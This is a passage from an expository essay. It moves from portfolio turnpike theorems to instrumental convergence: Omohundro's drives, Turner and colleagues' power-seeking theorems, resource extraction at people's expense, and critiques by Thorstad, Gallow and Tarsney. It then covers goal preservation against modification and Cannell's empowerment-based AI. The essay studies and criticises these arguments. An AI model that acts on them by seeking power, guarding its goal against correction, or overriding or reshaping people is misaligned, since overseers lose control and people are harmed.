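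For most utility functions, η changes with wealth. The debtor's η is 4 at $100, because a small loss would take a large share of the money left after the debt. It falls to 2.1 at $1,000 and 2.01 at $10,000. In *Portfolio turnpike theorems, risk aversion, and regularly varying utility functions* (1983), Gur Huberman and Stephen Ross proved that an investor's best portfolio approaches a limit as the horizon lengthens only if η approaches a limit as wealth increases. The converse holds under further conditions. The limiting portfolio is the best one for an investor whose η equals the limiting value at every level of wealth.

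As in the debtor's case, providing for poor outcomes in the distant future costs little today, so almost all of the investor's present wealth buys payoffs with no upper limit. *Turnpike Property and Convergence Rate for an Investment Model* (2014) quotes this explanation from Cox and Huang, who proved the first continuous-time version in 1992.

The early theorems assumed that returns in different years were independent. *Portfolio Turnpikes* (Dybvig, Rogers and Back, 1999) removed that assumption for complete markets, in which investors can insure against every risk. *Abstract, Classic, and Explicit Turnpikes* (Guasoni, Kardaras and colleagues, 2011) extended the result to a range of incomplete markets where interest rates, expected returns and volatility may change over time.

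Guasoni and colleagues compare an investor who has a general utility function U with one whose η is constant. Their main conditions are:

- **Preferences:** more wealth is always better, each extra unit adds less than the one before, and U′(x) divided by x^(−η) approaches a positive constant as wealth x increases.
- **Growth:** the value of the safe asset increases without limit.
- **Markets:** trading has no costs, nobody can make a riskless profit from nothing, and the highest achievable expected utility is finite.
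- **Timing:** the investor cares only about wealth on the final date.

Under these conditions, and some technical ones on how the market changes, the two investors' portfolios are nearly identical over any fixed opening period if the horizon is long enough. They can still differ near the end, as growth plans with different targets do.

Yamamichi (2025), in *Convergence Rates of Turnpike Theorems for Portfolio Choice in Stochastic Factor Models*, shows that the speed of convergence depends on how fast the present price of a distant dollar falls and how quickly the utility function comes to resemble one with constant η as wealth rises. The gap between portfolios usually shrinks exponentially, but the rate can be low. In the debtor's case, with interest at 3 percent, the gap takes about 23 years to halve. Dybvig and colleagues warn that convergence often takes too long to matter in practice.

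They also point out that the result fails for investors who withdraw money to spend along the way. These investors also have goals for near dates, when their wealth is still modest, so the shape of the utility function at ordinary levels of wealth continues to matter. *Turnpike Property and Convergence Rate for an Investment and Consumption Model* (2018) finds that the turnpike property holds for some combinations of preferences over spending and final wealth but not for others.

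A ceiling on what the investor wants also breaks the conditions. Haghani and Dewey capped their payout at $250, so money beyond that was worth nothing to the players. Even a player with η = 0 below the cap should therefore avoid staking everything. In simulations, fixed stakes of 10 to 20 percent reached the cap 95 percent of the time, compared with about 70 percent for stakes of 5 or 40 percent. In the experiment, 18 of the 61 players bet everything on a single flip, and 28 percent of players went bust. Samuelson showed that when utility has an upper limit and is finite at zero wealth, no fixed stake is best. The best strategy usually takes more risk than Kelly's when the investor is poor and less when the investor is rich.

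The turnpike can also produce a result that few people want, in which cautious savers take more risk than they would choose for themselves. Guasoni and colleagues consider a retirement fund that pools the savings of people with different attitudes to risk and maximises a weighted sum of their utilities. Suppose that, at today's wealth, members with η = 2 get half of the weight and members with η = 4 get the other half. The fund's own η is then 3 today but only 2.02 at ten times today's wealth, because the value of an extra dollar falls much faster for the cautious members as wealth grows. If the horizon is long enough, the manager should invest almost as if only the members with η = 2 existed, whatever positive weights the fund started with.

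A trustee who will pay out everything on one distant date can therefore leave much of the goal unnamed: what the money will buy, what fixed debts it must cover, and how the beneficiary feels about risk at ordinary levels of wealth. The trustee still needs the value of η at very large wealth, which is hard to find out because the beneficiary has never had such a fortune. A compromise stake doesn't help for long. In the coin game, with a stake of 15 percent over 300 flips, a beneficiary with η = 1 loses about a third of the game's value and one with η = 2 loses about half. Over 3,000 flips, both lose more than 95 percent.

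## Power as a subgoal shared by most goals

The trustee could invest without knowing what the money was for, because money buys both apples and bananas. Many people who study AI risk make a similar claim about power. They expect capable AI systems to protect themselves, gather resources and resist interference, because doing so helps with almost any final goal. If they are right, we could predict a system's first steps without knowing its final goal.

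*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", tendencies that are present unless something counteracts them. These include tendencies to self-improve, to protect their goals from modification and themselves from harm, and to acquire resources and use them efficiently. Omohundro allows for some exceptional systems that would want to change their own goals, but the abstract sets no condition on how far ahead a system looks.

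Bostrom named the idea the *instrumental convergence thesis*. Some subgoals would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals in many different situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His list resembles Omohundro's: self-preservation, keeping the same final goal, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. He avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge, and people have no urge to fill in a tax return even though doing so serves almost any final goal they might have.

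Bostrom pays more attention to time. He limits his self-preservation argument to goals that extend into the future, and he notes that a very high discount rate could discourage an agent from developing new technology. He also considers an agent that discounts exponentially while the speed of light limits how fast it can expand through space. He argues that the low present value of distant resources is not in itself a reason for this agent to stop expanding, because what it must give up to obtain them is discounted by the same factor.

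Suppose launching a space probe uses 1 unit of resources and brings in 10 units twenty years later. Launching is worthwhile if 10γ²⁰ exceeds 1, which requires a yearly discount factor γ above about 0.89. The condition is the same for a launch today and a launch in a million years, so an agent with γ = 0.95 will always find another launch worthwhile, while an agent with γ = 0.85 never will. Bostrom's reply shows that discounting doesn't end the expansion of an agent that already finds it worthwhile, but an impatient agent may not find it worthwhile to begin expanding.

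### Counting goals on a small map

Turner and colleagues made part of the thesis precise by counting goals on a small map. An agent starts at a junction with three exits and can never return to it. One exit leads to permanent shutdown. The left and right exits each lead to a separate hall with a front room and a back room. In the right hall, the agent can stay in either room or move between them. In the left hall, it can stay in the front room but has to leave the back room after one step, so it can be there at most every other step.

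Suppose some goal makes left strictly better than right. If we swap the reward of each place on the left with that of its counterpart on the right, right becomes strictly better, because the agent can do everything on the right that it could do on the left. So every goal that favours left has a partner that favours right. The reverse isn't true, because the swap leaves some goals that favour right unchanged. For example, if both back rooms earn 1 per step and everywhere else earns nothing, the agent goes right, where it can stay in the back room.

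There are 28 goals that give a reward of 1 per step in exactly two of the map's eight places, and comparing the best choices for them shows how large the advantage is. At γ = 0.9, going right is the only best choice for 10 of these goals, going left for 8 and shutting down for 7. For the other 3, left and right tie for best.

Most of these goals favour right over left under Turner and colleagues' definition, which requires only that, among all rearrangements of a reward function, at least as many strictly favour the first option as strictly favour the second. Here the count is 10 to 8. Right is a best choice for only 13 of the 28 goals, even counting ties, so it does not have an ordinary majority.

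The map also shows that power, the best normalised value averaged over many goals, can depend on patience. At every γ, shutdown has power 1/2, like the dead end in the earlier example, and the right-hand rooms have power 2/3, like the choice of two places. The front room on the left has power close to 2/3 when γ is near 0, but its power falls to 7/12 as γ approaches 1, because a patient agent that prefers the back room can spend only half its time there.

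### How the count changes with the discount factor

At γ = 0, an agent cares only about the next state. If rewards are independent and identically distributed, the left hall is as likely as the right hall to have the higher reward, and the rooms beyond them make no difference. In the example with 28 goals, the shutdown state and the two halls each give a reward under 7 of the goals, so no exit has an advantage. Such an agent has no bias towards keeping its options open, because options affect only later rewards.

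The swapping argument works at every γ, and Turner and colleagues use it to prove a general theorem about keeping options open. But the theorem applies only if the futures available after one action contain an exact copy of those available after the other, with corresponding rewards arriving at the same steps. They acknowledge that environments rarely have such strict symmetries.

A delay is enough to break the symmetry. Suppose going left takes an agent straight to one place where it can stay forever. Going right takes it to a choice of two such places, but it must first spend 10 extra steps in a corridor that earns nothing under any goal. If the rewards in the three places are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, right is best for a share of goals equal to

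(2/3)γ¹⁰.

Right is best for 23 percent of the goals at γ = 0.9 and for 60 percent at γ = 0.99. The share is more than half only if γ is above about 0.972.

Adding options at the end of the corridor raises the share of goals that favour going right much more for patient agents than for impatient ones. With unlimited places to choose from on the right, the share rises to 90 percent at γ = 0.99 but only to 35 percent at γ = 0.9, because the less patient agent would give up too much to reach those places. Most goals can therefore favour the option with less power, even when the other option offers far more choice.

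When γ is 1 and the agent maximises its average reward, delays of fixed length stop mattering and looser symmetries are enough for the proof. Turner and colleagues prove that such agents tend to end up in the larger of two sets of long-run destinations, where a destination is a place to stay or a cycle to repeat. In the corridor example, going right is now best for two thirds of the goals. On the small map, shutdown is the only best choice for 4 of the 28 goals, down from 7 at γ = 0.9.

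They apply this to Pac-Man, a video game in which ghosts chase the player through a maze. In one position, moving left leads to death, while moving elsewhere leaves thousands of possible long-run destinations. Most reward functions favour staying alive, although few of them resemble the game's usual score.

The theorem describes where agents end up, but not how or when they get there. An agent could idle for a long time before moving toward its best destination. But shutdown is irreversible, so an agent whose best destination lies elsewhere must avoid it from the first step.

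Turner and colleagues prove less about agents whose γ is just below 1. A state's power changes continuously with γ, so an action that leads to strictly more power at γ = 1 also does so when γ is close enough to 1. They leave for future work whether their results about which actions are optimal extend in the same way. Their often-quoted claim that very patient agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents is a conjecture extrapolated from the theorems.

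Gaining power can also require a detour. In one of their examples, an agent can go north to a state from which it can reach three final destinations, or north-east to a state from which it can reach only two of those three. Going north gives the agent more power (3/4 compared with 2/3), but it is optimal only for the third of goals that rank the extra destination highest. For the rest, the more direct north-east route is better. Power is an average over goals, and it is higher to the north because a few goals gain a lot from the extra destination while most lose a little from the longer route.

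The definition of power also assumes that the agent can find the best plan. Anyone who buys a lottery ticket could have picked the winning number, but that hardly gives them the power to win. Turner and colleagues therefore offer a second definition based on the plans an agent knows how to find. Under this definition, an agent can gain power just by learning more about its surroundings. It may also gain more power from two options it understands than from three it can't find.

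### Resources from places the agent does not care about

The map has no energy, matter or money, so it doesn't show that agents will collect them. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) models a world divided into regions. At each step, the agent acts in every region. Some actions need resources, and some produce them. The agent's utility depends only on the regions' final states, and the agent is *indifferent* to a region if nothing that happens there directly affects its utility.

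They prove that an agent will interfere in a region it is indifferent to if two conditions hold. First, it can extract resources there without permanently losing any, as when solar panels eventually generate the energy used to build them. Second, those resources let it achieve a better result elsewhere than it could without them. Every best plan then involves extracting resources from that region.

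One of their examples is a world made of bits. The agent can burn a bit, which permanently destroys it and yields one unit of energy, or spend one unit to switch a bit between 0 and 1. Suppose people live in a region of 10 bits, and the agent cares only about turning the 10 zeros in a second region into ones. Without touching the people's region, it can burn five of the zeros and switch the other five, ending with five ones. If it burns all 10 bits in the people's region, it can switch every zero and end with 10 ones.

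Caring about the people's region would protect it only if the agent cared enough. Suppose leaving the region untouched were worth 4 to the agent, and any interference would lose all 4. The agent would still burn the region, since 10 is more than 5 + 4. If the value were 6, it would leave the region alone. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove more generally that the agent still has an incentive to interfere as long as the gain elsewhere exceeds the most it could lose in the region.

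This also means that a powerful AI would not necessarily ignore Earth just because space contains far more energy, since it could use both. Anyone who claims it would leave Earth alone has to argue that it would lose more by taking Earth's resources than it would gain. Benson-Tilsen and Soares apply the same test to whether AI systems would prefer to trade with people. In their model, an agent trades only as long as it gains more by trading than by taking what it wants.

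Resources are attractive in the model largely because it ignores time. Only the final state counts, so an agent loses nothing by spending a thousand steps building solar panels before it does anything it values. An agent that discounted the future might skip the panels, just as the impatient fruit-pickers skipped the tool. The theorem also assumes that the extra resources would improve the outcome for the agent. This holds for an agent that wants to turn as many zeros as possible into ones, but not for one that wants to leave everything as it is.

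### Which goals belong in the count

Thorstad objects that agents act on their actual values, not on rearrangements of them. He imagines choosing between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. Swapping the two values would make him a robber, but this doesn't mean he nearly became one. If we add blackmail and murder to his options, most rearrangements of his values favour a crime. The added options don't make him more likely to commit one, because his upbringing and thinking didn't assign his values at random.

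Turner and colleagues accept that some rearrangements of a reward function are more likely to occur in practice than others, and that AI designers usually try to specify a good reward function. But they reply that it may still be hard to find one that avoids bad incentives.

Tarsney uses random goals to represent ignorance, not to describe how training works. On this view, the count identifies a default tendency. A warning about AI also requires an argument that developers can't be confident they have removed that tendency before they deploy a system. Tarsney considers it unclear whether this will be difficult. The answer depends on how well training works, so the mathematics can't settle it.

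A second objection from Thorstad is about how we describe the states. He replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless ones, which he calls Dreamland. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but can never leave, and it only counts sheep there. If the network is large enough, the theorems imply that most goals favour entering it.

In a simplified case, an agent can end up in shutdown, a workshop or a garden. If the rewards for these states are independent and identically distributed, shutdown is best for a third of goals. If we split shutdown into 98 states that differ only in the number of sheep, some form of shutdown is best for 98 percent of goals, although nothing important about the world has changed.

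The obvious reply is that an agent would value all 98 states about equally, so their rewards shouldn't be independent. Thorstad has some sympathy for this reply but thinks it gives up the original counting argument, which relied on treating different states as independent objects of desire. The theorems still hold once we specify which differences the goals respond to. In the courier's case, the address on the parcel determines which differences matter. For a future AI system, we have to assume which ones matter, and that assumption may determine whether most goals favour survival.

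The choice of random goals also affects which of Bostrom's subgoals most goals share. In *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow considers an agent with randomly selected desires and concludes that we should not expect its choices to favour its own survival, better reasoning, new technology or more resources. He does find that the agent tends to prefer choices that leave less to chance, preserve its desires or give it more choices later.

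Such biases can be small. Suppose an agent can have outcome A for certain, outcome B for certain, or an equal chance of C or D. If the values of the four outcomes are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, each sure outcome is best about 35 percent of the time and the gamble about 29 percent, because averaging C and D makes an extremely high value less likely. Either sure outcome counts as convergent by Gallow's standard, since its probability of being best exceeds one third.

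A critic objected that some of Gallow's cases involve only one choice, while subgoals matter because they put an agent in a better position to make later choices. Gallow replied that the simple cases introduce the main ideas and that the paper then extends its results to sequences of choices. His third bias resembles what Turner and colleagues found about keeping options open. But Gallow doubts that this bias would lead an agent to disempower humanity, since that could leave the agent with fewer other agents to interact with, and so fewer options.

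### How much power, and at what price

Tarsney proves that, even with random goals, neither power nor any other convergent subgoal ranks all the options an agent might face. For example, suppose one option brings outcome A for certain and another gives an equal chance of B or C. If the agent wants exactly one of the three outcomes, the gamble is better in two cases out of three, because only the gamble can bring about B or C. If it wants to avoid exactly one of them, the sure outcome is better in two cases out of three, because the gamble might bring about the bad outcome if that outcome is B or C. Without knowing which kind of goal the agent has, we can't say which option it will probably choose.

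Tarsney finds the thesis more useful for predicting agents that have a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. If every goal is scored from 0 for its worst outcome to 1 for its best, an agent that could bring about any outcome it liked with 99 percent reliability could expect at least 0.99, whatever its goal. No alternative could exceed that by more than 0.01, so taking this opportunity has low regret for every goal in the class.

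When gaining such power is risky, whether an agent should seek it can again depend on its final goal. If an attempt succeeds 60 percent of the time and otherwise leads to the worst outcome, an agent should refuse it whenever its present situation is worth more than 0.6. Delay matters too, although Tarsney's framework compares final outcomes without discounting for it. With γ = 0.95 per year, an outcome worth 1 in twenty years is worth only 0.36 today, so an agent that could get something worth 0.4 immediately would take that instead.

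The class must also exclude goals about how the agent gets its way. An agent that wants to act without coercion can't satisfy that wish by seizing power and then behaving well. Thorstad relies on this kind of goal when he separates three claims that writers on AI risk often conflate: that power is useful for many goals, that many agents will pursue it, and that many will pursue it so far that they permanently disempower humanity. Most people want some money, but very few seek control of the world. Thorstad attributes this partly to their low chance of success and partly to most people finding the prospect unappealing.

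In the world of bits, the disagreement can be stated in quantities. An agent disempowers people only if what it gains elsewhere outweighs the value it places on their fate. Thorstad describes one way this could happen, *rapid swamping*, in which an agent could achieve so much of its other goals that the gain outweighs any concern for people. Whether it can happen depends on how returns diminish. If each extra unit is worth as much as the last (η = 0), a large enough gain outweighs any fixed concern for people. If the total value of the gains has a ceiling, no gain can outweigh a concern larger than that ceiling.

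Thorstad argues that nobody has given a good reason to expect misalignment this severe. Sharadin (2024) is similarly sceptical. He examines two accounts of what it means for an action to promote a goal and argues that accepting either one weakens the case for catastrophe.

### Unintended goals in trained systems

Researchers have found unintended goals in small trained agents. Thorstad describes one that learned to open chests with keys. Where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. Collecting keys had been a subgoal during training, but the agent came to pursue it for its own sake.

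If the same thing happened with resources or survival, seeking power would depend less on patience. An agent that values resources only for their later use has to look ahead before it gathers them, whereas one that values them for their own sake will gather them even if it cares only about the next few steps.

Another agent, trained where trees were plentiful, learned to chop them down as quickly as possible, which led to deforestation in new environments. As long as trees are plentiful, fast chopping can be the best policy both for an agent that cares only about the next few steps and for one that wants a steady supply for years. The designers therefore couldn't tell from good training results which of the two they had produced.

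Thorstad expects language models to make fewer mistakes of this kind because they understand human instructions and values much better. He asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he suggested giving everyone tumours to speed up the research, the model refused and gave moral reasons. The refusal shows that it could recognise a terrible plan, but is weaker evidence about how a model would act over a long task, where it would have something to gain and nobody would point out the moral problem.

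These cases can't show how an agent's horizon affects its subgoals, because they don't compare agents with different horizons. A direct test would give one system several final goals and deadlines, in a setting where it could build a general tool. If patience makes agents alike, as it does in the orchard, the system's first move should depend on the final goal when the deadline is close but not when it is far away. Changing only the goal wouldn't show whether this dependence changes with the deadline.

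### Preserving a goal

Bostrom's list includes keeping the same final goal because an agent is more likely to work towards its present goal in the future if it still has that goal. An apple-lover and a banana-lover therefore both have a reason to preserve their final goals, but those goals are different.

This difference affects what they do in some situations but not others. Suppose an AI system can press a button that locks its goal in place. It has a reason to press the button whether it wants apples or bananas, so someone who doesn't know its goal can still predict that it has this reason. But suppose the apple-lover and the banana-lover are about to build a robot together and must choose its goal. Each wants the robot to share its own goal, so each will try to stop the other from choosing.

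The same problem affects Cannell's claim that patient agents share a plan to take control of the universe. Each agent wants control for itself, or for a successor with the same goal. Considered separately, the agents might take the same steps, but two of them in the same universe would be rivals.

An agent has a stronger incentive to preserve its goal when its discount factor, γ, is higher. Suppose the apple-lover picks 1 apple per step, and its goal will change to bananas after 100 steps unless it gives up some apples to prevent this. The apples it would pick after step 100 if it kept its goal account for 37 percent of its discounted total at γ = 0.99, but only 0.6 percent at γ = 0.95. It would give up at most that share to keep its goal, and nothing at γ = 0.

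Bostrom lists other exceptions. An agent might change its goal to become a more trustworthy partner, since others may refuse to deal with it unless they can see that it values keeping its promises. Other agents may reward or punish it for having certain goals. It may want to have different values. Or it might delete a part of its goal that takes up a lot of memory and is very unlikely to affect a decision.

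*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025) makes the more basic objection that an agent that abandons its goal doesn't thereby fail to take a necessary means to any goal it has. Suppose the apple-lover lets itself become a banana-lover on Monday night and ignores the apple trees on Tuesday. It did everything needed on Monday to get Monday's apples, and by the time it neglected apples on Tuesday, it no longer wanted them. According to this argument, the agent never failed to do what its goal at the time required.

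Critics reply that the agent makes its mistake on Monday night, when it still wants there to be apples on Tuesday and knows that keeping its goal is the way to get them. Giving up the goal then is like throwing away the only ladder the night before the harvest. The defence of the timing argument is that an agent without the ladder would fail at something it still wanted to do, whereas an agent without the goal would have nothing left to fail at.

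Critics have also expressed the disagreement as a choice between two ways of adding up the future. Let Vₜ(s) be the value that the agent's goal at time t assigns to state s. An agent might maximise

V₀(s₀) + V₀(s₁) + V₀(s₂) + …

which judges every date by its present goal, or

V₀(s₀) + V₁(s₁) + V₂(s₂) + …

which judges each date by whatever goal it has then. With the first sum, becoming a banana-lover costs the apple-lover all its later apples. With the second, the change costs nothing if bananas are as easy to get as apples.

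The second sum also creates an odd incentive to switch to a goal that is easier to satisfy. If the agent could choose to want air instead of apples, and to value each breath as much as a whole harvest, it would do so immediately. Such an agent doesn't protect its goal, but we couldn't rely on it to pick apples either.

The reward functions in the earlier examples work like the first sum, because they stay fixed while the agent plans. An agent that plans this way usually has a reason to protect a goal that extends into the future, and Gallow's bias towards preserving desires supports the same conclusion. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* challenges the assumption that an instrumentally rational agent must plan with a fixed goal. The paper doesn't show that AI systems will let their goals change, since developers or the training process could produce systems that plan with a fixed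 goal even if rationality doesn't require it.

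## AI objectives that leave the final goal unnamed

The AI systems in the last section seek power for themselves. In 2022, Cannell's *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* proposed building AI that seeks power for people instead. If power serves almost any final goal, such an AI could help people without anyone writing down what they ultimately want.

### Cannell's argument

Cannell argues that, as planning horizons get longer, the best plans for nearly all reasonable goals converge on gaining knowledge, wealth, health and influence. Cannell also claims that a measurable quantity called *empowerment* approximates this shared plan well enough to use in planning. A capable AI will need a model of the world that includes itself and other people, so it could estimate their empowerment as well as its own. A selfish AI and an altruistic one would then differ only in whose empowerment they maximise.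 Cannell concludes that an AI can be safe without a detailed model of human values if it empowers people and uses learned human values for the short term, where empowerment is a poor guide.

The essay argues that one of four claims must be true: goals don't converge on empowerment, approximations to empowerment are useless to an advanced AI, such an AI won't model itself and others, or altruistic and selfish AI differ only in whose empowerment counts. One commenter replied that all four could be false. Even if the last is true, it shows only that an altruistic AI would be about as easy to build as a selfish one, not that people would like what the altruistic one did.

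Cannell acknowledges that convergence also has a drawback. Both kinds of AI would begin by increasing their own abilities, so people could not tell them apart by their early words or actions. Cannell suggests testing them in simulated worlds and examining their internal workings.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, doubted in a comment that an AI would learn a robust concept of empowerment from training. Byrnes understands the ordinary concept but could not say how to spend $1 trillion to empower a pet turtle. Cannell replied that designers would build empowerment into the AI's objective, so the AI would not need to learn the concept from examples. Building it in requires an exact definition of empowerment.

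### What empowerment measures

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv defined empowerment in 2005 as a *channel capacity*, the term engineers use for the most information a communication line can carry. Here the person's actions are the message sent, and the later state of the world is the message received. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, write the empowerment of a state s as

E(s) = max I(A; S_T), where I(A; S_T) = H(S_T) − H(S_T | A).

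A is a sequence of T actions, S_T is the state after T steps, and H measures uncertainty in bits. The difference I is how much knowing the actions reduces uncertainty about S_T. The maximum is over all ways of choosing the actions at random.

If the outcome of every sequence of actions is certain, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states the person can bring about. Du and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that controls four doors. With every door shut, the person can only stay put, which is one outcome and 0 bits. Opening B gives two outcomes, or 1 bit, and opening C as well gives three, or about 1.6 bits. Opening A or D after that adds nothing, because A is too small for the person and D leads to the same place as C.

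Unreliable actions lower empowerment. If a person chooses between two rooms but ends up in the wrong one 10 percent of the time, empowerment is 0.53 bits instead of 1. If the person ends up in the wrong one half the time, it is zero.

Empowerment also depends on the horizon T. In an empty room of 10 by 10 squares, a person who can stay or move one square per step can reach five squares in one step from the middle and three from a corner, which gives an empowerment of 2.3 bits in the middle and 1.6 in the corner. An assistant with a one-step horizon would therefore keep the person away from the corners. Within 18 steps the person can reach all 100 squares from anywhere, so every position has the same empowerment of 6.6 bits. With a long horizon, empowerment therefore doesn't fall when a person loses options they can soon regain, but it would still fall if they were permanently locked in the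 corner.

Klyubin and colleagues measured the effect of an agent's actions on what it later senses. Cannell prefers to measure their effect on the later state of the world, because an agent could raise the original measure just by standing in front of a mirror. But another commenter pointed out that the revised measure can be high even when a person has no useful control. Suppose a machine encrypts everything someone does and uses the result to decide the fate of the universe. Each action leads to a different future, so the channel capacity between actions and futures is enormous, but the person can't tell which action leads to which future.

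### Sharing a plan's opening but not its end

In the comments, Cannell states the convergence claim as a limit. Let V(w) be the value a person assigns to a state of the world w, and P(w) the person's power in it. As the discount factor γ approaches 1, the plans that maximise

P(w₀) + γP(w₁) + γ²P(w₂) + …

are supposed to become the same as those that maximise the sum with V in place of P, for a wide class of goals. The theorems on power in the previous section don't prove this. They count the goals that favour one option over another, and don't show that maximising power is close to the best plan for each goal.

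The limit fails in a simple case. Suppose a person can earn one token a day for 100 days. A shop then opens and sells an apple or a banana for each token. For the first 100 days, an apple-lover, a banana-lover and someone who wants only power all do the same thing. When the shop opens, the first two spend their tokens on different fruit. The third never spends any, because each purchase leaves fewer options. If the fruit-lovers followed the third person's plan, they would get no fruit, however close γ is to 1.

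Charlie Steiner objected in the comments that an AI whose only objective is for people to be powerful would have a reason to stop them from using their power for anything that would reduce it. It would do even better by persuading them to want power for its own sake. Steiner compared this to rivers running into the sea and leaving no trace of where each one began.

Byrnes made a similar objection and added that the values furthest from empowerment are the ones that determine what people ultimately do with the future. In Byrnes's example, an AI could spend Monday gathering resources to give a person on Tuesday, or brainwashing the person to want more power so that they gather more resources from Tuesday onwards. Both would raise the person's later empowerment, and Byrnes could not see how the formula would favour the first.

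Cannell gave several replies to the concern that an AI would change people's values. He argued that an AI more capable than people could create wealth faster by itself than by remaking them, that an AI that truly empowered people would also give them power over itself, and that it would have to preserve whatever makes someone the same person in order to measure their empowerment over time. Steiner answered that a maximiser would treat identity as a constraint and change everything that the constraint allowed. Cannell partly concedes this in his essay, where he expects that people's minds could eventually limit their empowerment and that the AI would then try to change their minds. He believes such changes would probably be in people's long-term interest, but this depends on the convergence that Steiner and Byrnes dispute.

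Cannell agrees that a focus on the long term favours saving over spending. One remedy is to discount future empowerment at the rate people discount the future, so that the AI gives up some later options to have more soon. Cannell concedes that too much discounting makes plans for different goals diverge.

Suppose the people in the orchard have a γ of 0.9, which is too low for the general tool to be worth the wait. An AI that plans with γ = 0.99 will build the tool anyway, although the people would rather pick at once. An AI that plans with γ = 0.9 would avoid this delay, but it would have to start picking immediately, so it would need to know which fruit they want. It would then depend on the goal that Cannell hoped to leave out.

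A lower γ doesn't give the AI a reason to let people spend, either. Cannell argues that much apparent spending only converts one kind of power into another, as when dinner with friends turns money into social ties, but accepts that an expensive meal eaten alone is a pure short-term reward. Such a meal leaves the diner with fewer options at every later date, so it lowers discounted empowerment whatever the value of γ.

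That leaves the other remedy, which uses learned human values for the short term and empowerment for the rest. The designer must then decide where the short term ends and how much empowerment is worth relative to everything else. Suppose the AI values spending an amount c in a year at ln c, and values the money left after 10 years at w times its logarithm. Without interest, the best plan spends a fraction 10/(10 + w) of the money over the 10 years. If w is 10, it spends half, and if w is 90, it spends a tenth.

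The longer the short term lasts, the less w matters. Raising w from 10 to 90 lowers first-year spending by 80 percent if learned values cover 10 years, but by only 7 percent if they cover 1,000. Targets lose their influence in long growth plans in the same way. But to cover 1,000 years, the AI would need to know what people will want throughout that time, which is the problem empowerment was meant to avoid.

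People sometimes want to give up options altogether. One commenter mentioned tourists who take a submarine deep into the ocean and protesters who have themselves tied to a tree. Another, JenniferRM, asked what an empowering AI would do if someone decided to die after 500 years of life. Cannell expects that the AI would try to prevent this, and counts that in its favour because a well-aligned AI would do the same. A third commenter replied that euthanasia is legal in several countries and sometimes the right choice. Cannell accepts that the convergence claim does not hold for people who want to die, so their goals have to be excluded from those that empowerment serves.

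### Early experiments with empowering assistants

When Cannell wrote the essay, researchers had already tested assistants that increase someone else's options. *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques, 2021) trained an assistant to help a second agent, the leader, whose goal the assistant did not know. The assistant's reward was roughly the number of states the leader could reach. In a deterministic world, maximising this number also maximises the leader's empowerment.

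In one test on a small grid, the assistant learned to open a door for the leader. In another, the leader had to go down a tunnel to collect a reward. The researchers varied how many steps ahead the assistant counted the leader's options (1, 3 or 12) and the assistant's discount factor (0.1 or 0.7). The assistant moved out of the way when it looked far ahead, but blocked the tunnel when it had a short look-ahead and the higher discount factor.

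Counting the squares a leader can reach explains the failure. In three steps, a leader in an open room can reach 25 squares, but a leader inside a long, narrow tunnel can reach only seven. An assistant that counts three steps ahead therefore scores the tunnel as a loss of options, and if it gives later steps enough weight, it acts to prevent that loss. In 12 steps, a leader a short way into the tunnel can return to the room, so going in appears to reduce the leader's options much less. This supports Cannell's view that longer horizons help, but only because the leader can come back. If the tunnel led to something the leader wanted but allowed no return, looking further ahead would not raise the count.

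The researchers also tried a game of tag in which assistants protected a leader from pursuers. Rewarding the assistants for the leader's options worked better than training them directly on the leader's success. Cannell suggests this was because the leader's options change at every step, which gave the assistants more feedback to learn from.

Du and colleagues compared empowerment with *goal inference*, in which an assistant guesses the person's goal from their actions. A simulated person was trapped on a grid by blocks that only the assistant could move. The researchers ran 100 trials of each method with randomly placed goals, and counted a trial as a failure if the person had not reached the goal within 1,000 steps.

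When four blocks surrounded the person in the centre of the grid, an assistant choosing between two possible goals, one of them correct, always succeeded and took 2.6 steps on average. Its success rate fell to 55 percent when neither goal was correct, and to 50 percent when it treated every square as a possible goal. The assistant that maximised empowerment ignored the goal and always succeeded, but took 4.8 steps. It was therefore slower than an assistant with a short, correct list of goals, but more reliable than one without such a list.

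Many of the failures happened because the assistant put a block on top of the true goal, and the person then waited beside it. Since the person had stopped moving, the assistant learned nothing more about where they wanted to go.

In a second study, 20 people played *Lunar Lander*, a video game in which the player steers a spacecraft to a landing site. A program called a copilot could change their commands. Each person played 50 rounds with an ordinary copilot and 50 with one that also received a bonus for empowerment. True empowerment was too slow to compute, so the researchers simulated 10 random continuations from each state and measured how widely the final positions varied. People landed successfully in 33 percent of rounds with the bonus and 17 percent without it. They also found the game easier with the bonus, but the difference in how much control they felt was not statistically significant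 after correction for multiple comparisons.

Both copilots in this experiment still received a reward for landing at the right site, although they couldn't see where it was. The empowerment bonus had a weight of only 0.001. When the researchers made the bonus too large, the copilot overrode the player and hovered, because the craft couldn't go anywhere else once it landed.

Cannell blames the hovering on the game's short horizon. Landing would give more options than hovering if running out of fuel meant death and the pilot could live on for years after touching down. That is a fair reply when an action leads to something else, but it doesn't help when landing is what the person wanted and nothing comes after it.

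These methods were hard to use outside small worlds. In 2024 Vivek Myers and colleagues made empowerment easier to estimate by training a neural network to represent how present actions relate to future states (*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*). Their assistant did better than earlier ones in grid worlds, and they extended the method to *Overcooked*, a cooperative cooking game.

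### Writing only what is predictable

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies the idea to language models that help people write code. The assistant learns to complete text only as far as it is predictable and leaves the important design decisions to the person. A language model estimates the probability of each possible continuation, and the training data use the longest one whose total probability stays above a threshold.

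Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the next four pieces of text have probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.97 and 0.4. The first three together have a probability of 0.94, and adding the fourth lowers it to 0.38, so the assistant should write three pieces and stop. Under certain assumptions, the method approximates an upper limit on the empowerment of the text it completes, so the assistant learns to write the parts where the person's choice would have mattered least.

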